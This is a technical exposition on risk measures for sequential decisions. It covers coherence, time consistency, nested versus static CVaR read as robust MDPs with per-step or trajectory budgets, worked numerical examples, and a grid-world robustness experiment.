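Concavity means that spreading money over several bets never makes the score worse than the average of their separate scores. Value-at-risk is not concave. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At level 0.05, the value-at-risk of either loan is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. A lender who takes half of each loan loses something with probability 0.078, so the value-at-risk of the mixture is −50, which is worse than the loans' average of 0. CVaR at the same level improves from −80 for one loan to about −52 for the mixture.

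The representation theorem connects these axioms with robustness. With finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed convex set $\mathcal Q$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(G)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[G].$$

A minimum of expectations satisfies all four conditions. Conversely, a function that satisfies them is concave and positively homogeneous, so it is the minimum of the linear functions that lie on or above it. Each of these linear functions assigns a weight to every outcome. Monotonicity makes the weights nonnegative, and translation invariance makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

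For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times its nominal probability. The earlier farm, with a profit of −10, 0 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, had a CVaR of −5 at level 0.2. At that level, the adversary may multiply each probability by up to 5. It raises the probability of −10 from 0.1 to 0.5 and puts the remaining 0.5 on 0, so the expected profit is again −5.

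Positive homogeneity is the most debatable of the axioms, because a loss twice as large can do more than twice the harm. Dropping it gives the convex risk measures, which are concave in the convention for returns. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, credit their theory to Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied and to Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin. A penalty $c(Q)$ now takes the place of the set:

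$$\rho(G)=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[G]+c(Q)\bigr\},\qquad c(Q)=\sup_G\bigl\{\rho(G)-\mathbb{E}_Q[G]\bigr\}.$$

The second formula recovers the penalty for $Q$ from the risk measure, as the largest amount by which the measure's score for any return exceeds that return's expectation under $Q$. A coherent measure is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside a set and infinite outside it. Entropic risk, with its divergence penalty, is convex but not coherent. In the earlier gamble, a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 scored −0.247 at $\theta=2$. Doubling the loss makes the score nearly four times as bad, at −0.925, whereas CVaR would exactly double.

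### Plans that do not survive new information

These definitions apply to a single random return. In a decision process, the agent also gains information as it acts, and an agent that optimizes a risk measure of the whole return can then have a reason to abandon its original plan.

Suppose half of all seasons are free of pests and earn a farm a profit of 10. In the other half, pests arrive and the farmer must choose between a safe treatment that guarantees a profit of 4 and a gamble that yields 1 or 9 with equal probability. The farmer compares plans by CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average profit over the worst half of outcomes. Before the season, the worst half consists of all the pest seasons, so the safe treatment scores 4, the gamble scores 5, and the farmer plans to gamble. Once pests have arrived, the worst half of the gamble's remaining outcomes is the profit of 1, so the gamble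 scores 1 and the farmer switches to the safe treatment.

Time consistency rules out such reversals. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) traces the principle back to Richard Bellman: a policy designed at the first stage should not need changing later. For a family of risk measures, in which $\rho_t$ scores the return with the information available at step $t$, the condition is

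$$\rho_0(G)=\rho_0\bigl(\rho_t(G)\bigr)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

In words, replacing the future after step $t$ by its score at that step does not change today's score.

Even exponential utility can fail this test when the agent discounts future costs. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012), first presented in 2011, compares two possible bills, one for $1,000 due in a year with probability 0.3 and one for $2,000 due in two years with probability 0.1. With a yearly discount factor of 0.92 and $\theta=0.001$ per dollar, the entropic cost today is about $373 for the earlier bill and $367 for the later one, so the agent prefers the later bill. Just before the first year ends, with nothing new learned, the costs are $416 and $425, so the agent prefers the earlier bill.

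To stick to its plan, the agent would have to reduce its risk aversion in line with the discount factor, to $\theta=0.00092$ after a year, but it applies $\theta=0.001$ again. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), a survey, likewise finds that entropic risk is time consistent when its parameter stays constant in fixed monetary units.

### Applying the measure at every step

A nested risk measure obtains time consistency by construction. The agent starts from the last step, scores what can happen there, treats that score as a sure amount, and works backwards:

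$$\rho\Bigl(r_0+\rho\bigl(r_1+\cdots+\rho(r_{T-1})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Each $\rho$ uses the probabilities conditional on the state the agent has reached. In the pest example, once pests are present, nested CVaR at level 0.5 gives the safe treatment a score of 4 and the gamble a score of 1, so the farmer plans from the start to use the safe treatment if pests appear. This plan has a CVaR of 4 for the whole season, although a plan with a CVaR of 5 was available.

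Andrzej Ruszczyński applied this construction to MDPs in 2010, using a risk measure at each step that depends only on the current state and action. Cheridito and Kupper (2010) showed in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* that every time-consistent risk measure that is monotone and translation invariant has this form, a composition of one-step measures.

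Osogami recommended nested measures, which he called iterated risk measures, partly because the obvious alternative, adding up the discounted expected utility of each day's payment, does not account for accumulated losses. Compare a certain payment of $1,000 today with a 4.75% chance of having to pay $1,000 on each of 20 days. The second arrangement costs $950 on average but may cost $20,000, so a cautious person could reasonably prefer the first. No daily utility function can express this preference, because if a payment of $1,000 has disutility $u$, the second arrangement has an expected disutility of at most $20\times0.0475\,u=0.95u$, which is less than $u$. With no discounting, nested CVaR ranks the certain payment as better at every level below 0.95.

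### Nested CVaR as a robust MDP

The meaning of a nested measure is hard to see from its recursive definition. What does an average of the worst tenth of a set of averages of worst tenths tell the designer? In the 2012 paper that also covered exponential utility, Osogami answered with a robust MDP. For each state and action, let the ambiguity set be

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\Bigl\{p:\;0\le p(s')\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{for every }s',\quad\sum_{s'}p(s')=1\Bigr\}.$$

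The adversary may multiply the probability of each next state by at most $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. It makes a new choice at every step. By the theorem, maximising nested CVaR at level $\alpha$ under the nominal model over a finite number of steps is equivalent to maximising expected return against this adversary.

The proof compares two Bellman equations. In the robust problem,

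$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+v(s')\bigr),$$

and in the risk-sensitive problem,

$$w(s)=\max_a\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(r(s,a,s')+w(s')\bigr),\qquad s'\sim\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The first equation holds because the ambiguity set is rectangular. The second holds because CVaR is monotone, so a better continuation never lowers the score, and translation invariant, so rewards already collected can be moved outside the measure. After the last step, both values are zero. If $v$ and $w$ agree at the next step, both equations evaluate the same random quantity for any state and action. By the representation theorem, its CVaR is the lowest expectation over distributions that multiply no probability by more than $1/\alpha$, which is the minimum over $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. Every action therefore gets the same score in both problems, so the best actions and the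 values agree. Repeating this argument backwards shows that they also agree at the first step.

Osogami states this theorem for rewards that the state and action determine, but the same proof works when they also depend on the next state. When the immediate reward has its own random distribution, the adversary may distort that distribution too, under the same cap, and the agent applies CVaR to the reward before adding what follows. (Readers of the original should note that its formula for CVaR uses $\alpha$ for one minus the tail fraction, while its ambiguity set uses $\alpha$ for the fraction itself.)

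The computation is fast and needs no general-purpose solver. At each step, the agent sorts the next states from worst to best and gives each one as much probability as the cap allows, until the total reaches 1. The average under these probabilities replaces the ordinary average in the Bellman equation.

Osogami considered the cap too inflexible, however. A small $\alpha$ gives the good outcomes no probability at all, while a large one hardly raises the probability of rare disasters. He therefore extended the theorem to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. Each has a concave function $g$, and the adversary may raise the probability of any group of outcomes from $t$ to at most $g(t)$. If half the weight is on the mean and half on CVaR at level 0.1,

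$$g(t)=\tfrac12t+\tfrac12\min(10t,1).$$

The probability of a disaster can then rise from a nominal 0.01 to 0.055, while the best outcomes keep at least half their nominal probability. Under pure CVaR at level 0.1, the disaster's probability could rise to 0.1 and that of the best outcomes could fall to zero.

The correspondence extends to every coherent measure. Applying one at each step gives a robust MDP whose ambiguity set is rectangular by state and action. Conversely, the lowest expectation over any closed convex set of next-state distributions is a coherent measure. Some robust MDPs were therefore equivalent to risk-averse MDPs before anyone described them that way. For instance, Iyengar's set of distributions within relative entropy $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one corresponds to nested entropic value-at-risk at level $e^{-\varepsilon}$.

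An agent averse to bad luck still isn't necessarily protected where its model is weakest. In the earlier choice between pesticides, the robust agent kept the old product because the new one's higher estimated success rate rested on few trials. For a CVaR agent with $\alpha=0.5$ for both products, the adversary can double either failure rate. The old product's failure rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the new one's from 0.3 to 0.6, so their values are 2 and 4, and the agent switches to the new product.

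The designer can reproduce the robust choice by setting $\alpha=1$ for the old product and $\alpha=0.5$ for the new one. Osogami notes that the level can vary by state and action, just as the penalty can for exponential utility. The designer again has to know which estimates are weak.

### How the cap compounds

The cap applies separately at each step, so the likelihood ratio of a run over $T$ steps is a product of $T$ factors, each at most $1/\alpha$, and can reach $\alpha^{-T}$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and five steps, the adversary can make a run 100,000 times as likely as under the nominal model. CVaR of the whole return at the same level would allow a factor of only 10.

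Suppose a disaster requires five failures in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that its nominal probability is 1 in 100,000. The nested adversary can make each failure certain, so the agent plans as if the disaster were bound to happen. More generally, the adversary can force any transition with nominal probability at least $\alpha$. In an MDP where all possible transitions are at least that likely, nested CVaR is the worst possible return.

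A milder level at each step does not solve the problem. Keeping the total factor over five steps within 10 requires $\alpha\approx0.63$, because $0.63^5\approx0.1$. The adversary can then raise a failure probability of 0.1 to only about 0.16 at any one step, which gives little protection if the agent's model has a single serious error. Over an infinite horizon, the total factor grows without bound for any level below 1. Discounting reduces the weight of late rewards but does not limit how much the adversary can change the probabilities.

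### Dependence on when the agent learns

Nesting has another consequence, which Osogami illustrates with a journey. Traffic is normal with probability 0.9, and the trip then takes 10 minutes. Otherwise traffic is busy, and the trip takes anything from 20 to 80 minutes with equal likelihood. CVaR at level 0.5, applied once to the travel time, is the average of the slowest half of trips:

$$\frac{0.1\times50+0.4\times10}{0.5}=18\text{ minutes}.$$

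Now suppose that the traveller learns the state of the traffic before leaving and applies CVaR at both stages. In busy traffic the slowest half of trips averages 65 minutes, so the nested value is

$$\frac{0.1\times65+0.4\times10}{0.5}=21\text{ minutes}.$$

Both calculations use the same distribution of travel times. In the robust interpretation, the adversary first doubles the probability of busy traffic and then doubles the probability of a slow trip given busy traffic. This raises the probability of a trip longer than 50 minutes from 0.05 to 0.2, whereas applying the cap once could raise it only to 0.1.

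A risk measure is law invariant if it gives the same score to any two returns with the same distribution. CVaR applied once to the whole return is law invariant but, as the pest example showed, not time consistent. Nested CVaR is time consistent but not law invariant. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) studies monotone, translation-invariant measures that react to any loss that has positive probability, in a setting where new randomness arrives at every step. It proves that the only such measures with both properties are the entropic risks, including the risk-seeking versions with negative $\theta$, the mean at $\theta=0$, and the worst case as $\theta$ goes to infinity.

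The proof builds every return out of small coin flips. It starts with a fair flip that wins or loses $\varepsilon$ and adds the sure amount that makes the flip worth zero to the agent. For some value of $\theta$, the entropic risk of this compensated flip is also zero. If the flip is repeated until a stopping rule ends the sequence, time consistency implies that the whole sequence is worth its starting amount under both the agent's measure and the entropic one. With small enough flips and a suitable stopping rule, the distribution of the final amount can be made arbitrarily close to any bounded distribution. By law invariance, any other return with that distribution has the same score. In the limit, the agent's measure agrees with an entropic risk on every bounded return.

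Adding positive homogeneity leaves only the mean and the worst case, so no coherent measure between these extremes has both properties. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for finite scenario trees, where composing law-invariant coherent measures gives a law-invariant result only for the mean and the worst case. *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures* (2026) reports a similar restriction in continuous time: shortfall risk measures, a broad class, are time consistent only when the loss function belongs to a one-parameter family.

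How much this matters depends on whether the timing of information should affect the score. Grand-Clément counts the failure of law invariance among the main problems with nested measures. Beiglböck and colleagues fault the requirement itself, because ordinary law invariance treats a risk that resolves tomorrow the same as one that stays open until the end. They propose adapted law invariance, under which two returns must have the same score only if they match in both their distributions and how information about them arrives. Under a mild continuity condition and the requirement that any possible loss counts, the time-consistent measures with this property are exactly the nested ones built from law-invariant one-step measures. In the coherent case, each step takes the worst of a set of weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, a slightly larger class than Osogami's. Beiglböck and colleagues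 also show that the older theorem's restriction already holds with two periods.

The change of definition gives nested CVaR a principled foundation, but the nested value still depends on how the designer divides time into steps. Modeling the same journey as two steps instead of one raises the value from 18 to 21 minutes. A robust agent would have reason for this extra caution if the two stages involved separate estimates that could each be wrong. If the designer has only divided the time more finely, the adversary gets an extra move even though there is no new source of error. A level $\alpha$ therefore means little unless the length of the step is also specified.

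### General state spaces and soft penalties

Osogami's theorem covers finite problems with a fixed number of steps. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, extended the equivalence to continuous states and actions, unbounded costs and infinite horizons. In their model, the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. They proved that a Bellman equation holds and an optimal policy needs only the current state and, with a finite horizon, the time. With an infinite horizon and a coherent measure, the optimal policy is stationary under suitable bounds on costs and discounting. If costs are bounded, monotonicity, translation invariance and a continuity condition are enough instead of coherence.

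For coherent measures, the nested objective again equals a worst-case expected total, now over distributions of the disturbance. Bäuerle and Glauner point out that, for a fixed policy, this worst case is a coherent risk measure of the total cost. A nested measure is therefore also a single measure of the whole run, but its set of distributions reflects the structure of the process and may depend on the policy.

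*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) studies the robust problem directly, as a game in which nature sees the agent's action before choosing the disturbance's distribution. Both players have optimal strategies that do not randomise. A counterexample in the paper shows that the value can change if nature has to move first. The model also assumes that the function linking disturbances to next states is known. The paper describes this assumption as reasonable when the function represents a technical process or an economic calculation. It is less reasonable for a farmer who doesn't know how pests respond to a pesticide.

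Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, replaced the set with a general penalty. In their soft robust MDP, the adversary may choose any transition probabilities but pays $c(p)$ at each step. For a convex risk measure $\rho$ with that penalty, they proved that the robust and risk-sensitive problems have the same values, both satisfying

$$v(s)=\max_a\bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho\bigl(v(s')\bigr)\bigr\}.$$

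The ordinary robust MDP is one special case, and the discounted entropic recursion that Barillas and colleagues used for their consumer is another.

The two problems also agree for randomised policies, but only after a change to Ruszczyński's definition. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a certain reward of 0 and one with a certain reward of 10. Ruszczyński's version includes the coin toss in the risk measure, so CVaR at level 0.5 gives 0. The corresponding adversary can bias the coin, so its options depend on the policy. Zhang and colleagues average over the agent's choice and apply the risk measure only to the next state, which gives 5. Their adversary can change only the environment, as in a standard robust MDP. They proved that, with this definition, exact policy gradient, which improves a policy by small steps in the direction of higher value, converges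 to the best policy in finite problems. Ruszczyński's version may lack the property that the proof relies on.

They also used the equivalence to learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions. For the entropic case, let

$$Z(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\bigl[e^{-\theta v(s')}\bigr],\qquad v(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\log Z(s,a)\Bigr\}.$$

Because $Z$ is an ordinary average under the nominal model, an algorithm can fit it to samples by regression, without estimating the transition probabilities or solving the adversary's problem. Zhang and colleagues call their method robust fitted-Z iteration and bound the number of samples it needs when a general function approximator represents $Z$. An earlier method for learning robust policies from recorded data also had to fit variables for the adversary, and its guarantee required stronger assumptions.

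The logarithm makes the method sensitive to small errors in $Z$. With rewards of at most 1 per step, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\theta=0.1$, values can reach 100 and $Z$ can be as small as $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. Overestimating $Z$ by 0.00005 would then lower an action's estimated value by about 7.

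## The 2015 result: CVaR of the return as worst-case expected return

Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new allowance at every step, while static CVaR applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed that static CVaR equals the worst-case expected return when an adversary can change the transition probabilities at any step but has a single allowance for the whole run. They argued that this result supports using CVaR as one framework for both variable outcomes and faulty models. The equality holds if the adversary's changes can depend on the run so far, but the published statement does not include this dependence.

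### The dual form over whole runs

Take a problem with a fixed number of steps $T$ and a policy that never randomises. As before, $\omega$ is a whole run, $\bar P(\omega)$ its nominal probability and $G(\omega)$ its return. The dual form of static CVaR applies the earlier cap on outcomes to whole runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_Q\Bigl\{\sum_\omega Q(\omega)G(\omega):\;0\le Q(\omega)\le\frac1\alpha\bar P(\omega)\ \text{for every }\omega,\ \sum_\omega Q(\omega)=1\Bigr\}.$$

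The proof uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, in which the agent sets a target $z$ and pays for the average shortfall below it. For any target and any allowed $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[G]\;\ge\;z-\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[(z-G)^+\bigr]\;\ge\;z-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\bigl[(z-G)^+\bigr].$$

The first inequality holds because a return is never lower than the target minus the shortfall. The second holds because shortfalls are never negative and $Q$ multiplies no probability by more than $1/\alpha$. With the best target, the right side is CVaR, so the expected return under any allowed $Q$ is at least CVaR. The adversary reaches this value by multiplying the probabilities of the worst runs by the full $1/\alpha$ first, as in the single-step case.

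The cap explicitly limits only increases in probability, but it also limits decreases because probabilities must add up to 1. Chow and colleagues explained this in the conference's published reviews of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, after a reviewer noted that an adversary could also do harm by taking probability away from good runs. For example, let $\alpha=0.1$ and suppose the good runs have a nominal probability of 0.95. The bad runs can grow from 0.05 to at most 0.5, so the good ones keep at least 0.5. If the good runs start at 0.9 or less, however, the adversary can reduce their probability to 0.

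### From one ratio per run to one ratio per step

The dual form changes the probabilities of whole runs, whereas a robust MDP changes the probabilities of transitions. The chain rule of probability connects them. Let $q(s'\mid h_t)$ be the probability under $Q$ that the next state is $s'$ after the history $h_t$. From a fixed starting state,

$$Q(\omega)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t),\qquad \bar P(\omega)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\bar P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

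The likelihood ratio of the run is therefore a product of one ratio per step:

$$\frac{Q(\omega)}{\bar P(\omega)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\frac{q(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)}{\bar P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

In the other direction, any choice of next-state probabilities for every history defines a distribution over runs. Choosing $Q$ is thus the same as choosing the transition probabilities $q$, and the cap on runs becomes a cap on the product of the ratios:

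$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\min_q\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_q[G]:\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t\le\frac1\alpha\ \text{for every run}\Bigr\}.$$

This cap is the trajectory budget. Chow and colleagues state the same result for costs, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\alpha$, and observe that the adversary has to split a small budget over the trajectory, so it cannot cause the worst outcome at every step. Since the equality holds for each policy, the policy with the highest CVaR also has the highest worst-case expected return.

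The likelihood ratio of an unfinished run cannot exceed $1/\alpha$ either, because it is the average of the ratios of the run's possible continuations, weighted by their nominal probabilities. If the ratio so far is $m$, the product of the remaining steps' ratios can be at most $1/(\alpha m)$. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes how to track this limit with a running risk level, which starts at $\alpha$ and is multiplied by each step's ratio. When the level reaches 1, the adversary cannot raise the probability of any continuation and must follow the nominal model.

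The level can also fall during a run. If an event occurs that the adversary made half as likely as it is under the nominal model, the level halves and the budget for the rest of that run doubles. The adversary can therefore make some branches less likely early on and use a larger ratio later in those branches, which no per-step cap allows.

When the problem is discounted and has no final step, Grand-Clément imposes the same cap on the product after every finite number of steps. If the policy randomises, the adversary can bias the agent's own choices, as in Ruszczyński's nested version. Godbout and Durand avoid this by considering only deterministic policies.

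### The trajectory budget and the per-step cap compared

Consider a run of two independent steps. Each pays −1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and $\alpha=0.1$. The mean return is −0.2. Two losses have probability 0.01 and exactly one loss has probability 0.18, so the worst tenth of runs consists of all the double losses and half of the single ones:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(G)=\frac{0.01\times(-2)+0.09\times(-1)}{0.1}=-1.1.$$

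Nested CVaR scores each step at −1, because a loss fills the whole worst tenth of that step, and the total is −2.

The nested adversary can multiply the probability of a loss by 10 at both steps, which makes both losses certain and the double loss 100 times as likely as before. An adversary with a trajectory budget of 10 can make only one loss certain. If it forces the loss at the first step, the running level rises from 0.1 to 1, so the second loss keeps its nominal probability of 0.1. The expected return is then $-1-0.1=-1.1$.

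The adversary could also leave the first step alone and force a loss at the second, or spread its budget over both steps. For example, it could raise the probability of a loss at the first step to 0.55, then set the probability of a loss at the second to 2/11 if the first step produced a loss and to 1 if it did not.

| Run | Nominal model | Trajectory budget, all at step 1 | Trajectory budget, spread | Cap at every step |
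|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, loss | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Loss, no loss | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No loss, loss | 0.09 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No loss, no loss | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −2 |

The gap widens in longer problems. With ten such steps, the mean is −1, static CVaR is about −2.85 and nested CVaR is −10.

The figure of −1.1 is the average return over the unluckiest tenth of runs if the nominal model is right, and the average over all runs if one of the two losses has become certain. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives both interpretations of static CVaR, as aversion to aleatoric uncertainty or as robustness to epistemic uncertainty. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the worst-case expected return is natural when a policy will run many times,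 because luck then averages out. Someone who will run the policy only once has more reason to care about the tail.

On the robust reading, the expected return is at least −1.1 in every changed model within the budget. If each loss really has probability 0.3, the double loss is 9 times as likely as in the nominal model, which is within the cap of 10, and the true expected return is −0.6. The lower bound is higher for smaller errors. If each loss has probability 0.2, the largest ratio is 4, so the bound is the CVaR at level 1/4, which is −0.8, and the true expected return is −0.4. The CVaR of one policy at all levels thus gives lower bounds on its expected return for errors of every size, measured by the largest likelihood ratio of any run.

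A milder rectangular cap of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ at each step would also keep the product within 10, but the worst expected return would then be only about −0.63, because the adversary could not use the full factor of 10 on a single step. *ACReL* (2021), which trains an agent against an adversary with a budget for the whole run, argues that this budget is also more practical, because it corresponds to a specific CVaR level, while a per-step limit is hard to set.

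Chow and colleagues describe the rectangular set as very conservative and their own as much less so. This is true of the two-step example and of many others, but there are exceptions. Suppose that half of all runs reach a state where the return is −5. The other half reach a state where it is −10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. At level 0.5, static CVaR is

$$\frac{0.1\times(-10)+0.4\times(-5)}{0.5}=-6.$$

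Nested CVaR is −4 in the second state and −5 in the first, so the worst half is the first state and the total is −5. Static CVaR is more conservative here. Its adversary lowers the probability of the second state from 0.5 to 0.2, then makes the loss of 10 there certain, which multiplies the probability of that loss by 5 in a single step. The nested adversary can multiply a probability by at most 2 at each step.

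The 2012 "lightning does not strike twice" model of Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu also limits the adversary over a whole run, by letting it depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times. Chow and colleagues consider the trajectory budget analogous, because it limits the sum of the logarithms of the ratios. With $k=1$ and a per-step cap of 10, the two-step example again gives −1.1. The models differ when errors are small and frequent. A trajectory budget lets the adversary change every step a little, whereas $k=1$ allows only one change, however small. The counting model also assumes that the agent can see how many departures have occurred, which Grand-Clément notes is a strong assumption for an agent that ordinarily observes only the states.

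### The adversary needs a memory

The adversary's probabilities $q(s'\mid h_t)$ depend on the whole history in the derivation above, but only on the time, the current state and the action in the 2015 proposition. Grand-Clément credits the 2015 paper with the robust formulation but writes it with history-dependent probabilities, and says these are necessary in general. A small calculation shows that the difference affects the value.

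At step 1 the agent receives −1 or 0 with equal chance. At step 2 it moves, whatever happened, to one and the same middle state. At step 3 it again receives −1 or 0 with equal chance. There are four possible runs, each with probability 1/4, and the returns are −2, −1, −1 and 0. At level $\alpha=3/4$, the worst three quarters are the three runs with at least one loss, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{3/4}(G)=\frac{-2-1-1}{3}=-\frac43.$$

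To reach this value, the adversary must give each of these three runs a probability of 1/3 and the run without a loss a probability of 0. A loss at step 1 then has probability 2/3. A loss at step 3 has probability 1/2 if there was a loss at step 1, as in the nominal model, and is certain if there was not. The adversary's transition probabilities from the middle state must therefore depend on whether there was a loss at step 1.

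An adversary without memory can't do this. It picks one probability $p$ of a loss at step 1 and one probability $q$ of a loss at step 3. The cap of 4/3 means that no run may have a probability above 1/3, so

$$pq\le\tfrac13,\qquad p(1-q)\le\tfrac13,\qquad (1-p)q\le\tfrac13.$$

Adding the first inequality to each of the others gives $p\le2/3$ and $q\le2/3$. The product $(\tfrac23-p)(\tfrac23-q)$ is therefore not negative, and multiplying it out gives

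$$p+q\;\le\;\tfrac32\bigl(\tfrac49+pq\bigr)\;\le\;\tfrac32\bigl(\tfrac49+\tfrac13\bigr)=\tfrac76.$$

The expected return is $-(p+q)$, so its minimum is −7/6, which the adversary reaches with $p=2/3$ and $q=1/2$. The published equality would require a minimum of −4/3.

CVaR is still a lower bound on the expected return under any memoryless change within the budget, because an adversary with memory can do everything that one without memory can. But CVaR may rank policies differently from the worst expected return under memoryless changes. Suppose the agent could take a certain return of −1.25 instead of the gamble. CVaR favours the certain return, because −1.25 is better than −4/3. An agent that guards only against memoryless errors keeps the gamble, whose worst expected return under those errors is −7/6. This difference matters when interpreting CVaR as robustness to model error, because misjudging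 the entries in a table of transition probabilities is a memoryless error.

If the policy depends only on the state and the time, the adversary needs to remember only the running risk level. In the example, the level on arrival at the middle state is $\tfrac34\times\tfrac43=1$ after a loss and $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$ after no loss. At level 1 the adversary cannot change the probabilities at step 3, and at level 1/2 it can double the probability of a loss there. The adversary could instead remember the total reward so far, because whether a run belongs in the worst tail depends only on its return. The 2015 proposition is therefore correct if the state already records that total. It also gives the right value in the two-step example, where the adversary can use its whole budget at one step without using the history.

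### A cap on total divergence

Entropic value-at-risk is the lowest expected return when the adversary faces a cap of $\log(1/\alpha)$ on the divergence of the whole run. Grand-Clément defines it from entropic risk by choosing the most favourable risk parameter:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G)=\sup_{\theta>0}\Bigl\{\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)-\frac1\theta\log\frac1\alpha\Bigr\}.$$

By the chain rule for the divergence, the cap applies to the expected total over the steps:

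$$\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}D\bigl(q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]\le\log\frac1\alpha.$$

The trajectory budget keeps the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at or below $\log(1/\alpha)$ on every run, while the divergence cap limits only its average under the changed model. Every change that satisfies the trajectory budget therefore satisfies the divergence cap, so entropic value-at-risk is never higher than CVaR at the same level.

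In the two-step example with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary raises the probability of a loss to about 0.738 at each step, using half of the allowance of $\log10\approx2.30$ each time. The expected return is then about −1.48, between static CVaR at −1.1 and nested CVaR at −2. The double loss becomes about 54 times as likely, which the trajectory budget would forbid. It is allowed here because the limit applies to the average log-likelihood ratio, and runs that have become less likely bring that average down. If the full allowance were available at each step, the value would be −2, as with nested CVaR, because making a loss of probability 0.1 certain uses a divergence of exactly $\log10$.

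Grand-Clément writes this set, too, with history-dependent probabilities, but the adversary doesn't need them when the policy depends only on the state and the time. The worst distribution is then the tilted one from exponential utility, for some value of $\theta$ or in the limit as $\theta$ grows. The weight $e^{-\theta G}$ is a product with one factor per reward, so the factors for past rewards cancel when the adversary chooses the next transition's probabilities. In the example with the middle state, the adversary sets the probability of a loss to about 0.76 at both steps, regardless of the first step's outcome, and the value at level 3/4 is about −1.52.

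Like the divergence cap, the trajectory budget links probabilities across times and states, so its ambiguity set is not rectangular. Grand-Clément derives both sets for a fixed policy. The formulas evaluate a given policy, and finding the best policy is a separate, harder task. Chow and colleagues proposed a value-iteration algorithm for finding it, but later work refuted the algorithm.

### What kind of error the budget describes

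The reviewers accepted the mathematics, but one found the budget neither intuitive nor realistic. It is unclear why errors in a model should obey a cap on the product of their ratios, other than to make the theorem work. Chow and colleagues replied that rectangular sets are often too conservative to be useful, and mentioned Bayesian priors on the unknown parameters as an alternative.

Mannor and colleagues had explored a different approach, which puts a probability distribution on the errors. If errors occur independently and with the same probability in each state, the number of errors in a run will almost always stay below some limit. If their sizes are independent and identically distributed, a similar limit holds for the sum. Chow and colleagues said their budget resembled this approach, but that relating it rigorously to a statistical model of parameter uncertainty needed further work.

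Unlike Iyengar's confidence regions, the 2015 result gives no rule for setting $\alpha$ from data. The budget therefore does not reflect how well the evidence supports the nominal model, and neither does the penalty in exponential utility.

### The grid-world experiment

The experiment in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* has a simulated vehicle cross a map of 64 by 53 cells, 80 of which are obstacles. The vehicle can move to any of the four neighbouring cells, but with probability 0.05 it goes to a random neighbour instead. Every move earns −1 until the vehicle reaches its destination. Hitting an obstacle earns −40 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.95, driving forever would earn −20 in total, so a collision is twice as bad as never arriving.

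Chow and colleagues used their value-iteration algorithm to compute policies at 21 levels of $\alpha$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. On the map used for planning, lower levels gave slightly longer routes and fewer collisions. To test robustness, they compared the policy for $\alpha=0.11$ with the risk-neutral policy ($\alpha=1$). They told a reviewer that 0.11 had no special meaning and was just one of the 21 levels.

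Both policies were planned on the original map and then tested on maps with errors. In each new map, every obstacle had a 50% chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell in a random direction, as might happen if a terrain survey were inaccurate. Each policy was run 20 times on each of 20 such maps, for a total of 400 runs per policy.

| | Risk-neutral policy | CVaR policy, $\alpha=0.11$ |
|---|---|---|
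| Failed runs out of 400 | more than 120 | 5 |
| Failure rate | more than 30% | 1.25% |
| Average return of successful runs | −18.137 | −18.878 |

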